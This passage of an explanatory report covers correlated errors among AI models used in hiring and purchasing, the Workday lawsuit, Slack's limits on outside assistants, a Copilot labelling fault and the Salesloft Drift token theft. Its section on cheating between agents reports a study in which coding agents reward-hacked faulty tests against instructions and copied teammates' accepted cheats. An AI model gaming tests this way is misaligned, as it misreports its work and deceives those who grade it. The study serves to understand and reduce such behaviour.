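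Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because many multiple-choice questions contain one especially tempting wrong answer, and two models can both choose it without having much else in common. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by using other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong option was. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and measured how similar two models' writing was by how well a compression program could shrink their responses together. On a scale where 0 means no more shared error than expected and 1 is the maximum, the pairs with the most similar writing averaged 0.167 and those with the least similar averaged 0.086. Picking dissimilar models might therefore reduce the excess by about half. The correction matters less to a rejected applicant, because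 ten employers would share a mistake that tempts every model.

Groups of models with identical pairwise figures can also differ in how often the whole group fails. Suppose three models each miss two of four questions, and any two of them have one missed question in common. If all three miss the first question and each misses a different one of the remaining three, they all fail together on a quarter of the test. If each pair shares a different question instead, the three never all miss the same question.

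Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, directly measured how often a whole group of models fails on the same problem. Chen gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 language models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%. Two standard statistical models, fitted to the overlap in errors between pairs of language models, predicted only 2.1% and 2.3%. The size of this gap is uncertain because 17 is a small number of problems, and some of these apparent failures could be errors in the answer key.

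Asking several models and taking a vote may not help much either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and could outvote those that were right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar problem in forecasting. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

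*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested twelve models on programming and found correlated failures throughout, but less correlation among the stronger models. Kim and colleagues found the opposite on multiple-choice questions, so it is not clear that institutions will share more errors as models improve.

### From shared errors to rejection everywhere

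Kim and colleagues also simulated how correlated ratings affect applicants. Every firm offered the same job and interviewed the top quarter of its ranking. If 20 firms ranked people at random, the expected share of applicants with no interview would be 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. When each firm picked one of the 20 language models at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If every firm used the same model, the figure would be 75%, because they would all interview the same quarter. Some of these people were presumably a poor fit for the job, so the percentages include correct rejections.

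Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, investigated where the agreement comes from. They compared two versions of each of ten open models released in 2025 or later. The base version was trained only to predict text, and the post-trained version was trained further to be useful as an assistant. Each model repeatedly chose which of two candidates to interview for jobs in 76 mostly graduate occupations. The researchers counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival. Ten independent coin tosses would exclude about 1% of candidates. The base models excluded 5.6%, and the post-trained models 17.3%.

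Most of this increase arose because post-training made the models better at judging qualifications. They gave more weight to skills, degrees and job history, so they agreed more often about who was better qualified. But the same training also made eight of the ten models less favourable to older candidates. On average, the post-trained models excluded 20.1% of the older group and 14.5% of the younger one. The test used short profiles instead of full CVs, and the models were small enough to run on a single processor, so the percentages may not carry over to the products that employers buy.

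*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from real decisions, though they involved a different kind of algorithm. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants through online games. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to compare how applicants and the client's current employees play, and the model then either recommends an applicant or does not. The records cover 3.4 million people and 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

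Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation for any of them. If the four decisions had been independent, the average rejection rate of 41.8% would have left only about 3% without one. Among those who applied for ten positions, 4% got none, again more than chance would predict. Only 42 models served more than one company, so most of these people had faced several different models. But pymetrics supplied all the models and reuses an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so several employers' decisions often rested on the same performance.

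Rejected applicants could still suit other employers. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run about 940 randomly chosen people through 495 models, and 52 of the models recommended even the least favoured person. The difficulty was reaching the right employer. In a simulation where people applied for related jobs, an applicant had to make 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

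### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California may decide how far a supplier is responsible for such patterns. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's hiring software, and every one turned him down. According to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*, one rejection came in the middle of a weekend night, which led him to suspect that no person had read his application. In February 2023 he sued Workday, although it was not the employer for any of these jobs. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed, partly because Workday might have acted as the employers' "agent", in the legal sense of a party that acts on another's behalf.

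In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join an age discrimination claim as a group. Winston Cooks' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), an announcement by one of the applicants' law firms, invited people who had applied through Workday since September 2020 to join by 7 March 2026, and more than 15,000 did. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports that Lin also ruled that the case can cover uses of the software outside California. She allowed a claim that the software treats gaps in employment as a sign of illness or disability to proceed. Workday told ITPro that its tools consider only job qualifications and that its customers make the hiring decisions.

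As of early December 2026, no court had decided whether the software discriminates. In September the applicants asked for permission to sue as a class over age, sex, disability and race (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). On 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up the existing age group. The hearing on the age group is scheduled for 9 March 2027 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

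Workday defends itself largely by arguing that its customers have little in common. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software and that each switches on and sets up the disputed features itself. It adds that two different companies built those features and trained them on different data. If the features behave differently from one employer to the next, Mobley's rejections are less likely to have a single cause, and a joint lawsuit makes less sense. But employers with separate setups can still reject the same people. Most pymetrics clients had their own model, and they still rejected the same people more often than chance would predict.

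### Agents that choose what to buy

Institutions that let agents choose their suppliers may also come to share spending habits. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market to study this in *Magentic Marketplace*, a project led by Microsoft. Some agents represented businesses, and others represented customers, who might want a restaurant that serves particular dishes and has free parking. The customers' agents could search for businesses, ask them questions, receive offers and pay. The researchers invented all the customers, restaurants and building contractors, so they knew which purchase would have been best.

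When the search tool worked ideally, the top models got customers close to the best possible results, but they did much worse as the market grew. Every model also strongly favoured the first offer it received. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as advantageous as better quality. If the invented hospital's agent bought infusion tubing this way, a wholesaler could win the order by answering a second sooner than a rival with a better product.

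Position on a page has a similar effect. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. For each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, they generated 500 versions of the page, shuffling the products and randomly changing prices, ratings, review counts and labels such as "Sponsored". They then asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick one product for a typical person. Because position was random, product quality could not explain a consistent preference for one place on the page.

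They analysed the choices with a standard model in which each product *j* gets a score *U*ⱼ, and the chance that the agent picks it is exp(*U*ⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(*U*ₖ) over all eight products. For GPT-4.1, being in the top row rather than the bottom added 1.045 to a product's score, and being in the first column rather than the last added 1.122. The top-left product is therefore almost nine times (exp(2.167)) as likely to be picked as an identical one at the bottom right. If all eight products were identical, the top-left one would get about 37% of purchases and the bottom-right one about 4%, instead of 12.5% each.

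All three models favored the top row, but they favored different columns. Claude chose more often from the middle two, and Gemini tended to choose from the right. Telling a model to ignore position made little difference, and the bias remained when Allouah and colleagues replaced the page with a plain list of product data. When Google moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from a preview to its official release, the model went from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top. A seller could suddenly lose much of its business after such an update, even if its product and its customers' needs hadn't changed.

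Some newer models still favor an option because of its position. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), models chose between two software tools with neutral descriptions. OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models chose the first tool 80% to 97% of the time, while Claude chose it only 21% of the time, a strong preference for the second. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found a weaker preference for the first option, which was chosen in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, though several of the models tested were old or small. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found little position bias in most of the models it tested, and more among the human participants. Because the bias varies between models, a buyer would have to test its own agent and repeat the test after each update.

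Human shoppers also favour what they see first, but they differ in what they notice and how far they read. If a hundred hospitals used GPT-4.1 and saw eight equally good wholesalers in the same order, about 37 would buy from the one at the top left. Whoever arranges the page would have great influence over which suppliers survive, even though every hospital made an acceptable purchase.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

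In all these hiring and shopping experiments, the errors coincide because the models are alike or work from the same evidence. Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. It could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code that produced whatever the test expected. Researchers call this kind of cheating *reward hacking*, which means exploiting flaws in the grading to earn a passing score.

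When agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid also put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. In these teams, 33% of agents cheated before the record held anything to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. An institution could easily write such a sentence without meaning to encourage cheating.

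Rejecting the cheat gave only partial protection. In one experiment, a second AI reviewed the submissions and approved one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. Vaid offers two explanations, which may both be true: an "accepted" label works as permission, and any visible cheat, even a rejected one, shows other agents a method that passes the test.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheater in each network. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% after one round to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, cheating reached only 12%. In small teams, two warnings almost eliminated cheating, but a warning was much less effective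 once the cheat had been marked as accepted in the record.

The effect did not appear on a second problem, where none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a teammate's accepted cheat. That may not hold for every Claude model. In another study Vaid cites, the earlier Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems.

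Something similar could happen in purchasing, although Vaid did not test this. Suppose the hospital's agent may spend up to £20,000 per order and splits a £30,000 order in two. If the purchasing system accepts both halves, agents in other departments or hospitals that can read the record may start doing the same. Using several models might not prevent this, since accepted cheats raised cheating in every OpenAI model Vaid tested and in two open models from other developers. Showing agents fewer of each other's past actions might help more, but it would also stop them from learning useful methods.

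### What can be said for a common model

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the fear of exclusion rests partly on a mistake. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper. They point out that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without work however the firms choose. Even when firms share a ranking, rejection by one need not mean rejection by all, because once the first firm hires its top candidate, the runner-up becomes the next firm's first choice. In their example, three candidates compete for two jobs and every possible ranking is equally likely. A given candidate then has a one in three chance of ending up jobless, whether the firms share an algorithm (2 of 6 cases) or use separate ones (12 of 36).

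This argument is sound when the number of places is fixed, but many institutions decide by a threshold. A bank may lend to everyone who scores above a certain level, and a benefits office may pay everyone who qualifies. The ten-employer example also works this way, since each employer rejects 20% of qualified applicants regardless of how many others it has accepted. In such cases, a shared error can leave someone with nothing without giving their place to anyone else. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that exclusion would rise under a fixed threshold, but they doubt that separate algorithms would create more jobs.

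A shared model can benefit applicants. In another of Kim and colleagues' simulations, each firm had one job to fill and applicants could choose between offers. When all the firms used the same model, applicants who got jobs ended up at firms they liked better, because the favoured applicants had more offers to choose from. The number of applications a person sent also mattered less. With random rankings, someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, but only about twice as likely with a shared model. The firms did best when each used a recent model from a different company, which suggests that the models' accuracy can matter more to employers than their variety.

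People share biases too, which is another defence of common models, but they do not necessarily make the same decision about the same person. Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which researchers had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The original study had found discrimination against Black applicants, with large differences between firms. In the reanalysis, rejection by every firm was about as common as it would be if the firms had decided independently. The comparison with pymetrics is imperfect because some of these companies may have used algorithms, and because Bommasani and colleagues had to treat CVs that differed in some details as the same applicant, which could hide some agreement between employers.

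The best argument for a common model is probably that one repair can help everyone who uses it. If ten employers share a model that is biased against older applicants, its supplier can fix the bias for all ten at once, whereas ten different models or ten groups of managers would have to be corrected separately. Hedden and Raghavan add that bias may be easier to detect when outcomes depend on a single ranking. They also suggest combining many algorithms into one shared system, which would keep much of the benefit of using different algorithms, though they are unsure whether this is practical.

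Someone still has to notice the problem before it can be repaired, and no employer can see from its own files that the people it rejects are also being rejected everywhere else. Bone and colleagues therefore want regulators to run standard audits that compare bias across firms. These audits would need records that follow the same applicants between employers. Bommasani and colleagues had such records only because pymetrics agreed to provide them, and their access ended on 31 December 2025.

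## Searching an institution's own records: Slack's limits on outside assistants

In the hiring and shopping experiments, the researchers gave each model the material it needed. An assistant inside an institution usually has to find its material first, and whether it can depends partly on the company that owns the software where the records are kept. In May 2025 Slack, a workplace messaging service owned by Salesforce, restricted how other companies' assistants could copy and search its customers' messages.

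### How an assistant finds a passage

A retrieval system first splits documents, emails and messages into short passages. A keyword index records which passages contain each word. A semantic index stores each passage as a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*. A language model produces the embeddings so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.

When someone asks a question, the system turns it into a list of numbers too and looks for the passages with the closest lists. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the question's list **q** and a passage's list **d**, which is **q**·**d** / (|**q**||**d**|). It is 1 when the lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With lists of only two numbers, a question at (3, 4) scores 0.96 against a passage at (4, 3) and 0 against one at (4, −3). Real embeddings usually have hundreds or thousands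 of numbers.

The model receives only the question and a few top-ranked passages, so its input doesn't show whether a better passage ranked just too low to be included or was never searched.

### Copying the records or querying them live

One way to search several systems is to copy their contents into a central index. The search supplier downloads the institution's existing messages and files, along with a list of who may read each one, and updates the index as staff write, edit and delete. When somebody asks a question, the supplier searches the index, removes any passages that person isn't allowed to read and passes the rest to the model. Nia, which sells such an index for Slack, says it does a first download and then receives updates within seconds.

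The alternative is to query each system live, so the supplier keeps no lasting copy of the records. When someone asks a question, the supplier's assistant sends a search request to the mail system, the document store and the messaging service, usually with an access token for that person. Each system runs its own search, applies its own permissions and returns a few results, which the assistant combines for the model.

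A central index tends to give better answers to broad questions, because the supplier can rank mail, messages and documents on one scale and improve the search itself. With live queries, the answer depends on each owner's search tool. Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API* says that its live service offers semantic search only to customers whose plans include it, and only for queries phrased as questions. Other queries get a keyword search, in which "plan" finds "planning" but "revenue" does not find "profit". Slack's *assistant.search.context method*, the technical reference for the same service, limits each request to 20 results and advises developers to make fewer than ten requests per question. An assistant that follows this advice gets at most 180 results, which is plenty for finding one decision but may be too few for counting a year's complaints about a room-booking system.

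Live queries handle changes in permission better than copies do. Slack makes this case in *Securing the Agentic Enterprise* (2025), contrasting its own search, which applies a change at the user's next query, with copies that wait for an overnight update. Under an overnight schedule, someone who leaves a disciplinary committee at noon could still search its messages that afternoon. More frequent updates shorten this delay, provided they cover membership as well as messages.

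Copying the data also gives thieves a second place to steal it from. But live search can leak data too, for example if an assistant uses private messages to write an answer and posts it where everyone can read it. To prevent this, Slack returns only public results when the request comes from a public channel.

The two designs also distribute power differently. If the owner of the records cuts off a supplier that has a copy, the supplier may still be able to answer from the records it has already copied. With live queries, the owner decides how many results to return, how to rank them and which customers get the better search, and can stop the service at any time. But a central index makes the institution more dependent on the search supplier, which holds copies of everything.

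### What Slack changed

Other software exchanges data with Slack through its *application programming interfaces* (APIs), sets of commands that programs can send. Slack's earlier developer terms (2022) forbade using the APIs to compete with Slack but did not specifically forbid bulk export or lasting indexes. Slack's *Secure Data Connectivity for the Modern AI Era* (2025) announced new terms on 29 May 2025, which applied immediately to new apps and from 30 June to existing ones. The new terms generally required companies that sold apps for Slack to list them in its Marketplace, a directory of apps that Slack reviews.

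Under the version of its terms that took effect on 10 October 2025, Slack (2025) bars outside suppliers from training language models on its customers' data, exporting messages and files in bulk without a further agreement, and using one organisation's data to benefit another. Suppliers that use live search may not build lasting copies, archives or indexes, but they may store results briefly if the app needs them to work, or for longer if the law requires it. Slack (2025) explained that month that the storage rule applies only to third parties, so a customer can still build its own index.

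Slack's October terms ban *training* language models on Slack data, but an assistant may still give a model the messages it has just retrieved, which is the main purpose of Slack's live search. Some accounts make the restriction sound broader. For example, National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025), a law firm's briefing from August, describes a ban on using the data in language models.

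Slack also cut the speed at which some apps can read messages. Under Slack's *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025), a commercial app outside the Marketplace can make one request per minute, for up to 15 messages. An app that a customer builds for itself can make at least 50 requests per minute, for up to 1,000 messages each. At those rates, downloading a million messages would take the commercial app about 46 days and the customer's own app about 20 minutes. Marketplace apps kept their higher limits, but the ban on bulk export still applies to them.

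The lower limits applied immediately to new installations. Slack planned to extend them to existing installations on 2 September 2025, postponed this to 3 March 2026, and then dropped the plan. An institution that had installed an unlisted app before the change could therefore keep its faster access, while one that installed the same app afterwards was subject to the lower limits.

The technology news site The Information first reported the story. The key point of McLaughlin and Palazzolo's *Salesforce Blocks AI Rivals From Using Slack Data* is that the block applies even when the customer wants to give the outside firm access. The best-known firm affected, the search company Glean, could no longer add Slack messages to its long-term index. Glean told customers that the change was "hampering your ability to use your data with your chosen enterprise AI platform", according to a Reuters report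 carried by Cyprus Mail, *Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data according to reports* (2025). Glean also warned them that their results would now depend on the quality of Slack's own search.

Glean's description matches Slack's terms, though Glean had a commercial interest in complaining. Dust, a smaller assistant supplier, temporarily stopped importing Slack messages for new customers. In a notice last updated on 23 July, Dust said it was splitting its app in two to meet the new requirements and working with Slack on a Marketplace listing.

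### Security, competition or both

Slack gave security and privacy as its reasons for the limits. An app that can read whole conversations can copy large amounts of sensitive material, and Slack had not vetted the apps outside its Marketplace. It also argued that bulk copies can undermine access controls such as membership of a private channel. Both concerns are real. A customer may approve an app without knowing how well its maker protects the data, and if the data leaks, the people who wrote the messages suffer.

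Critics saw a competitive motive, since Salesforce sells its own AI products. Tech Trenches' *Salesforce Locked Slack for Privacy, Then Opened It for a Partner* (2026) notes that Slack's own AI had been reading the same message history since 2024. It quotes Wyatt Mayham, who runs an AI consultancy, calling the change "pulling up the ladder". The National Law Review's briefing reports that many in the industry thought Salesforce wanted the conversations for its own AI.

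Security does not fully explain the rules. Slack lets approved suppliers export messages for legal searches and archiving, so it accepts that outside firms can hold large copies safely under some conditions. It could have offered search firms a similar arrangement, with inspections and a duty to apply permission changes quickly. A permission error is much more likely to expose something in a search index than in an archive, because the whole staff uses the index while only a few specialists read the archive. That is a good reason for stricter conditions, but a weaker reason to refuse a vetted supplier that the customer has chosen.

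In February 2026 Slack (2026) announced the release of its search API and a Model Context Protocol server, so that outside agents could search messages live without keeping them. Unlisted commercial apps still cannot use the search API. In June Anthropic launched Claude Tag, which puts its assistant into Slack channels as a shared team member. According to Tech Trenches, it reads a channel's history and keeps context over time. This weakens the argument that outside assistants must never retain anything, although Anthropic may have accepted protections that other suppliers have not.

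Salesforce's decision to invite Claude Tag into Slack is also hard to explain if the company only wanted to keep rivals out. *Salesforce employees are confused about why the company is promoting a competitor* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some employees worried Claude Tag competed directly with the company's own Slackbot and Agentforce. Rob Seaman, Slack's general manager, had said in 2025 that Slack was not blocking outside AI altogether and wanted to become a hub for it. The evidence best fits that plan, with Salesforce deciding which competitors to let in and on what terms.

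March (2025), in *Salesforce Is Not the Only Tech Provider Blocking AI Tools*, described the Slack decision as part of a wider pattern of business software companies restricting AI tools. Similar disputes have reached the public web, where some shopping sites refuse outside agents and an EU decision deals with the sharing of Google's search data. As of late 2026, Slack is more open than it was in mid-2025, but it still bars outside suppliers from building a lasting index from its live search.

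### A university with one source closed

A hypothetical example shows how a missing source affects an assistant's answers. A university's handbook says that doctoral students can claim £600 towards a conference. In February the finance office emails a proposal to raise this to £900. In March the graduate committee agrees in a Slack channel to pay £900 to final-year students from April, because the budget won't cover everyone. It later approves two exceptions in the same channel, but nobody updates the handbook.

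In May a new administrator puts four questions to the university's assistant.

| Question | Mail, documents and messages | Mail and documents only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much can a final-year student claim? | £900 | £600; the finance office has proposed £900 |
| Who proposed the increase? | The finance office | The finance office |
| Why do other students get less? | The budget would not cover everyone | The handbook gives every student £600 |
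| Has the committee made exceptions? | Yes, two | No record of any |

Without the messages, the assistant gives a final-year student £300 too little. The answer looks sound because it cites a real handbook and email that the administrator can open. The correct answer to the second question gives the administrator another reason to trust it. She may also take "no record of any" to mean there were no exceptions. The committee members would spot the mistakes at once, but they already know the rules and have no reason to ask.

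Live search might still miss the decisive message. Suppose that message reads "ok, 900 for finalists from April", and the assistant searches for "conference travel limit". A keyword search would miss it because the two have no words in common. A semantic search is more likely to find it, especially if someone mentioned conferences nearby. Slack can also return the messages just before and after a result, but this helps only if the search finds something in that conversation.

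Temporary failures can produce the same kind of answer. When an app makes too many requests, Slack returns an error and a waiting time, according to Slack's *Rate limits*. If the assistant ignores the error and answers from the other two systems, the administrator sees nothing unusual. A better assistant would name each source it searched and each one that failed. The university could also run a weekly set of test questions, each with an answer in only one system. If all the questions with answers in Slack start to fail, there is probably a problem with the connection.

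### A fault inside Microsoft's own system

Having the company that stores the records also search them avoids some of these problems, but it doesn't guarantee that the search follows the customer's rules. Microsoft runs both the Outlook mail system and the Copilot assistant, and in early 2026 Copilot summarised emails that customers had configured it to exclude.

Microsoft's customers can label an email confidential and set a policy that stops Copilot from using anything with that label. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a fault that let Copilot process labelled emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders despite such a policy. Customers first reported the fault on 21 January. Microsoft attributed it to a "code issue" in an advisory of 3 February and was rolling out a repair by 10 February. In a test after the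 repair, Copilot behaved as intended, replying that it had found a relevant email but could not disclose the contents because of the label.

Microsoft confirmed the fault in a statement to ITPro (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). It said Copilot had returned confidential emails only to the users who wrote them, and nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. The notice also appeared on a support site for staff of England's National Health Service (NHS). The NHS said no patient data had been exposed, according to a BBC report that Ada Derana republished.

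The fault was therefore much less serious than a leak to outsiders. The rules on who could read an email still worked, and only the rule on whether an assistant could process it failed. But customers had set up that rule specifically for Copilot. A hospital might have used it to keep staff complaints out of AI summaries, and its settings would have looked correct throughout. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros points out that checking the Sent Items folder seems an easy test for Microsoft to have run before release. Customers could also have run it, by sending a labelled message about a made-up project and asking Copilot about it.

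In November 2026 Microsoft began letting customers add a link to their own compliance guidance to the message people see when such a policy blocks Copilot (Redmond, 2026, *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages*). The change is small, but it directs staff to guidance when the assistant withholds something. The administrator at the invented university had no such warning.

### What an institution can secure by contract

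Slack's API terms are a contract between Slack and an app's developer. They give no rights to anyone else, so a university whose search supplier loses access has to rely on its own agreements with Salesforce and the supplier. The National Law Review's briefing warns that, unless a customer has negotiated otherwise, Salesforce can change the terms by giving notice, and continued use counts as acceptance.

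The university should first ask for the right to export its records, including private channels where the law allows, in a format that other software can read. Zulip's *Who owns your Slack history* (2025) gives an example of the risk of limited export rights, although Zulip sells a competing chat product. In June 2025 the organisers of Kubernetes, a large software community, learned that they would lose their sponsored Slack plan in less than a week. They had a decade of messages to save and could export only the public channels. A paying university would normally have better terms than a sponsored community, but it should check in advance which channels it can export.

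If the university receives an export of two million messages but no record of who belonged to which channel, it can't safely let staff search them. The contract should therefore cover membership lists and changes to them, as well as message edits and deletions. It should also specify whether a search supplier of the university's choice may hold this data, because a right to export data does not necessarily include a right to pass it on.

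Notice periods should reflect how long it takes to replace a system. Slack announced its new terms 32 days before they applied to existing apps. If the university needs six months to move to another search system, it could ask for six months' notice, with its existing access continuing during that time. It could also require its search supplier to report within a day when a source becomes unavailable. The developer has little protection itself, because Slack can end the API contract without cause or notice and caps its own liability at $100. A small college may have little power to negotiate any of this alone, but a group of universities buying together might have more.

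The university can also build its own index, since Slack exempts customers' internal apps from the lower rate limits. It would then have to pay for the system and keep the permissions up to date itself, and it would still depend on Slack's interface for new messages. Slack's *Trouble with custom apps* (2025) records that on 26 September 2025 a software change wrongly applied rate limits to customers' own apps for about three hours. An index the university had already built could still have been searched that afternoon, though its Slack messages would have been a few hours out of date.

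## One supplier with keys to hundreds of organisations: the Salesloft Drift theft

Slack's rules limited how outside assistants could use the access that customers had given them. Attackers can also steal that access. In August 2025 someone used tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent owned by Salesloft, to copy data from several hundred organisations.

### How an assistant gets standing authority

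Assistants commonly connect to other software through OAuth, a standard that lets one program use an account in another without knowing the password. Suppose the supplies manager at the invented hospital wants an outside assistant to read her mailbox. The assistant sends her to the mail provider's own sign-in page to enter her password. The page then lists the requested access, called the *scope*, such as permission to read mail but not send it. She gives her *consent* by clicking a button. In many institutions, an administrator can consent once for everyone.

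The provider then issues an access token, which the assistant attaches to each request for mail. Most access tokens work for anyone who holds them, and they often expire within hours. The provider can also issue a *refresh token*, which the assistant exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires, so that the manager doesn't have to sign in again each time. A refresh token may stay valid for months, allowing the assistant to read the mailbox at any hour, even long after the manager has forgotten that she connected it.

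*Revocation* cancels the tokens, so the assistant needs fresh consent. The manager, an administrator or the mail provider can do this. Changing the password may not be enough, because the tokens work without it. Revocation can also take time to have an effect, because some systems check a token's digital signature themselves instead of asking a central service whether the token is still good. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that access through such tokens cannot always be revoked everywhere at once. A cancelled token may then keep working until it expires.

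### Why the keys collect in one place

An assistant that works while its users are away needs access to its refresh tokens, so the supplier usually stores them on its own servers. If a supplier has 700 customers and each connects three systems, it holds at least 2,100 sets of tokens. Each customer sees only its own three connections and decides whether to trust the supplier with those, so nobody decides whether one company should hold all 2,100.

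A thief who reaches the supplier's store of access tokens doesn't have to break into the customers one at a time. The customers' systems will accept the tokens because each customer has already approved that access. Assistants add to the problem because they are more useful when they can reach more records, so customers have a reason to give them more tokens.

Customers could keep the tokens on their own servers and let the supplier's assistant send requests through those servers. The tokens would then no longer be stored in one place, but each customer would have to protect its own, and a small charity may be worse at that than a software company.

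### The theft

Salesloft sells software for sales teams. Many of its customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where companies keep their sales and customer support records. According to Salesloft, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, an intruder got into the company's account on GitHub, a service for storing program code, between March and June 2025. The intruder then entered the cloud environment where Drift ran and took the tokens for its customers' connections.

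The thefts from Salesforce ran from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report from Google's threat intelligence group. The thief exported large volumes of data from many companies. The records covered customer accounts, possible sales, support cases and the people who used the system, including their names, email addresses and phone numbers.

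Larsen and colleagues concluded that the thief mainly wanted more credentials. After copying the data, the thief searched it for passwords and keys to other cloud services. Support cases are a likely place to find them, because people sometimes paste login details into requests for help. The theft could therefore endanger systems that their owners had never connected to Drift.

On 20 August, 12 days after the first known use of the stolen tokens, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app marketplace. Salesloft at first indicated that the theft had affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce, but on 28 August Google reported that the thief had also used Drift's tokens on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens, disabled the connection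 and advised Drift's customers to treat every token they had given it as potentially compromised.

Salesloft took Drift offline and changed the stolen credentials. It later restored the link between its main platform and Salesforce, The Record reported.

The number of victims is less certain than the dates. In August, Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. Austin Larsen, who co-wrote the Google report, later told The Record that there were at least 700 victims. Neither figure measures how much data each organisation lost.

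It is also unclear how the theft was discovered, and Larsen and colleagues do not say who first noticed it. In September, CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into its GitHub account or what they did inside its systems.

Google said that the theft did not result from a flaw in Salesforce's core platform and that nobody had compromised Google Workspace itself. Both platforms accepted valid tokens, as OAuth requires. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the thief tricked Drift's language model, and an ordinary calendar program with the same tokens would have been just as useful to the thief.

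### Comparing exposure

A rough way to compare designs is by their exposure, *E* = *N* × *B* × *T*, where *N* is the number of organisations whose tokens a supplier holds, *B* is the breadth of each token's permission and *T* is how long each token stays valid.

The table applies this to a supplier with 700 customers and assumes that each has 20 collections of records, such as support cases or contracts, of which the assistant needs only two. A long-lived token works until someone revokes it, which took 12 days, or 288 hours, in the Drift case. The short-lived token is assumed to last one hour. According to *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026), that is the longest lifetime recommended in the final guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued in September 2026.

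| Token | Organisations | Collections it can read | Hours valid | Exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broad, long-lived | 700 | 20 | 288 | 4,032,000 |
| Narrow, long-lived | 700 | 2 | 288 | 403,200 |
| Broad, one hour | 700 | 20 | 1 | 14,000 |
| Narrow, one hour | 700 | 2 | 1 | 1,400 |

The exposure in the last row is 2,880 times smaller than in the first, but the loss from a real theft would shrink far less. One reason is that the thief took refresh tokens as well as access tokens, according to The Hacker News, and could probably have used the refresh tokens to keep getting new one-hour access tokens until 20 August. *T* would still have been 288 hours, and only the narrower permission would have reduced the exposure, to a tenth.

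The formula also assumes that losses grow steadily with time, but software can copy records very quickly. At the limits Slack sets for its customers' own apps, an app can copy three million messages in an hour. Once a thief has copied everything a token gives access to, they gain only what staff write afterwards.

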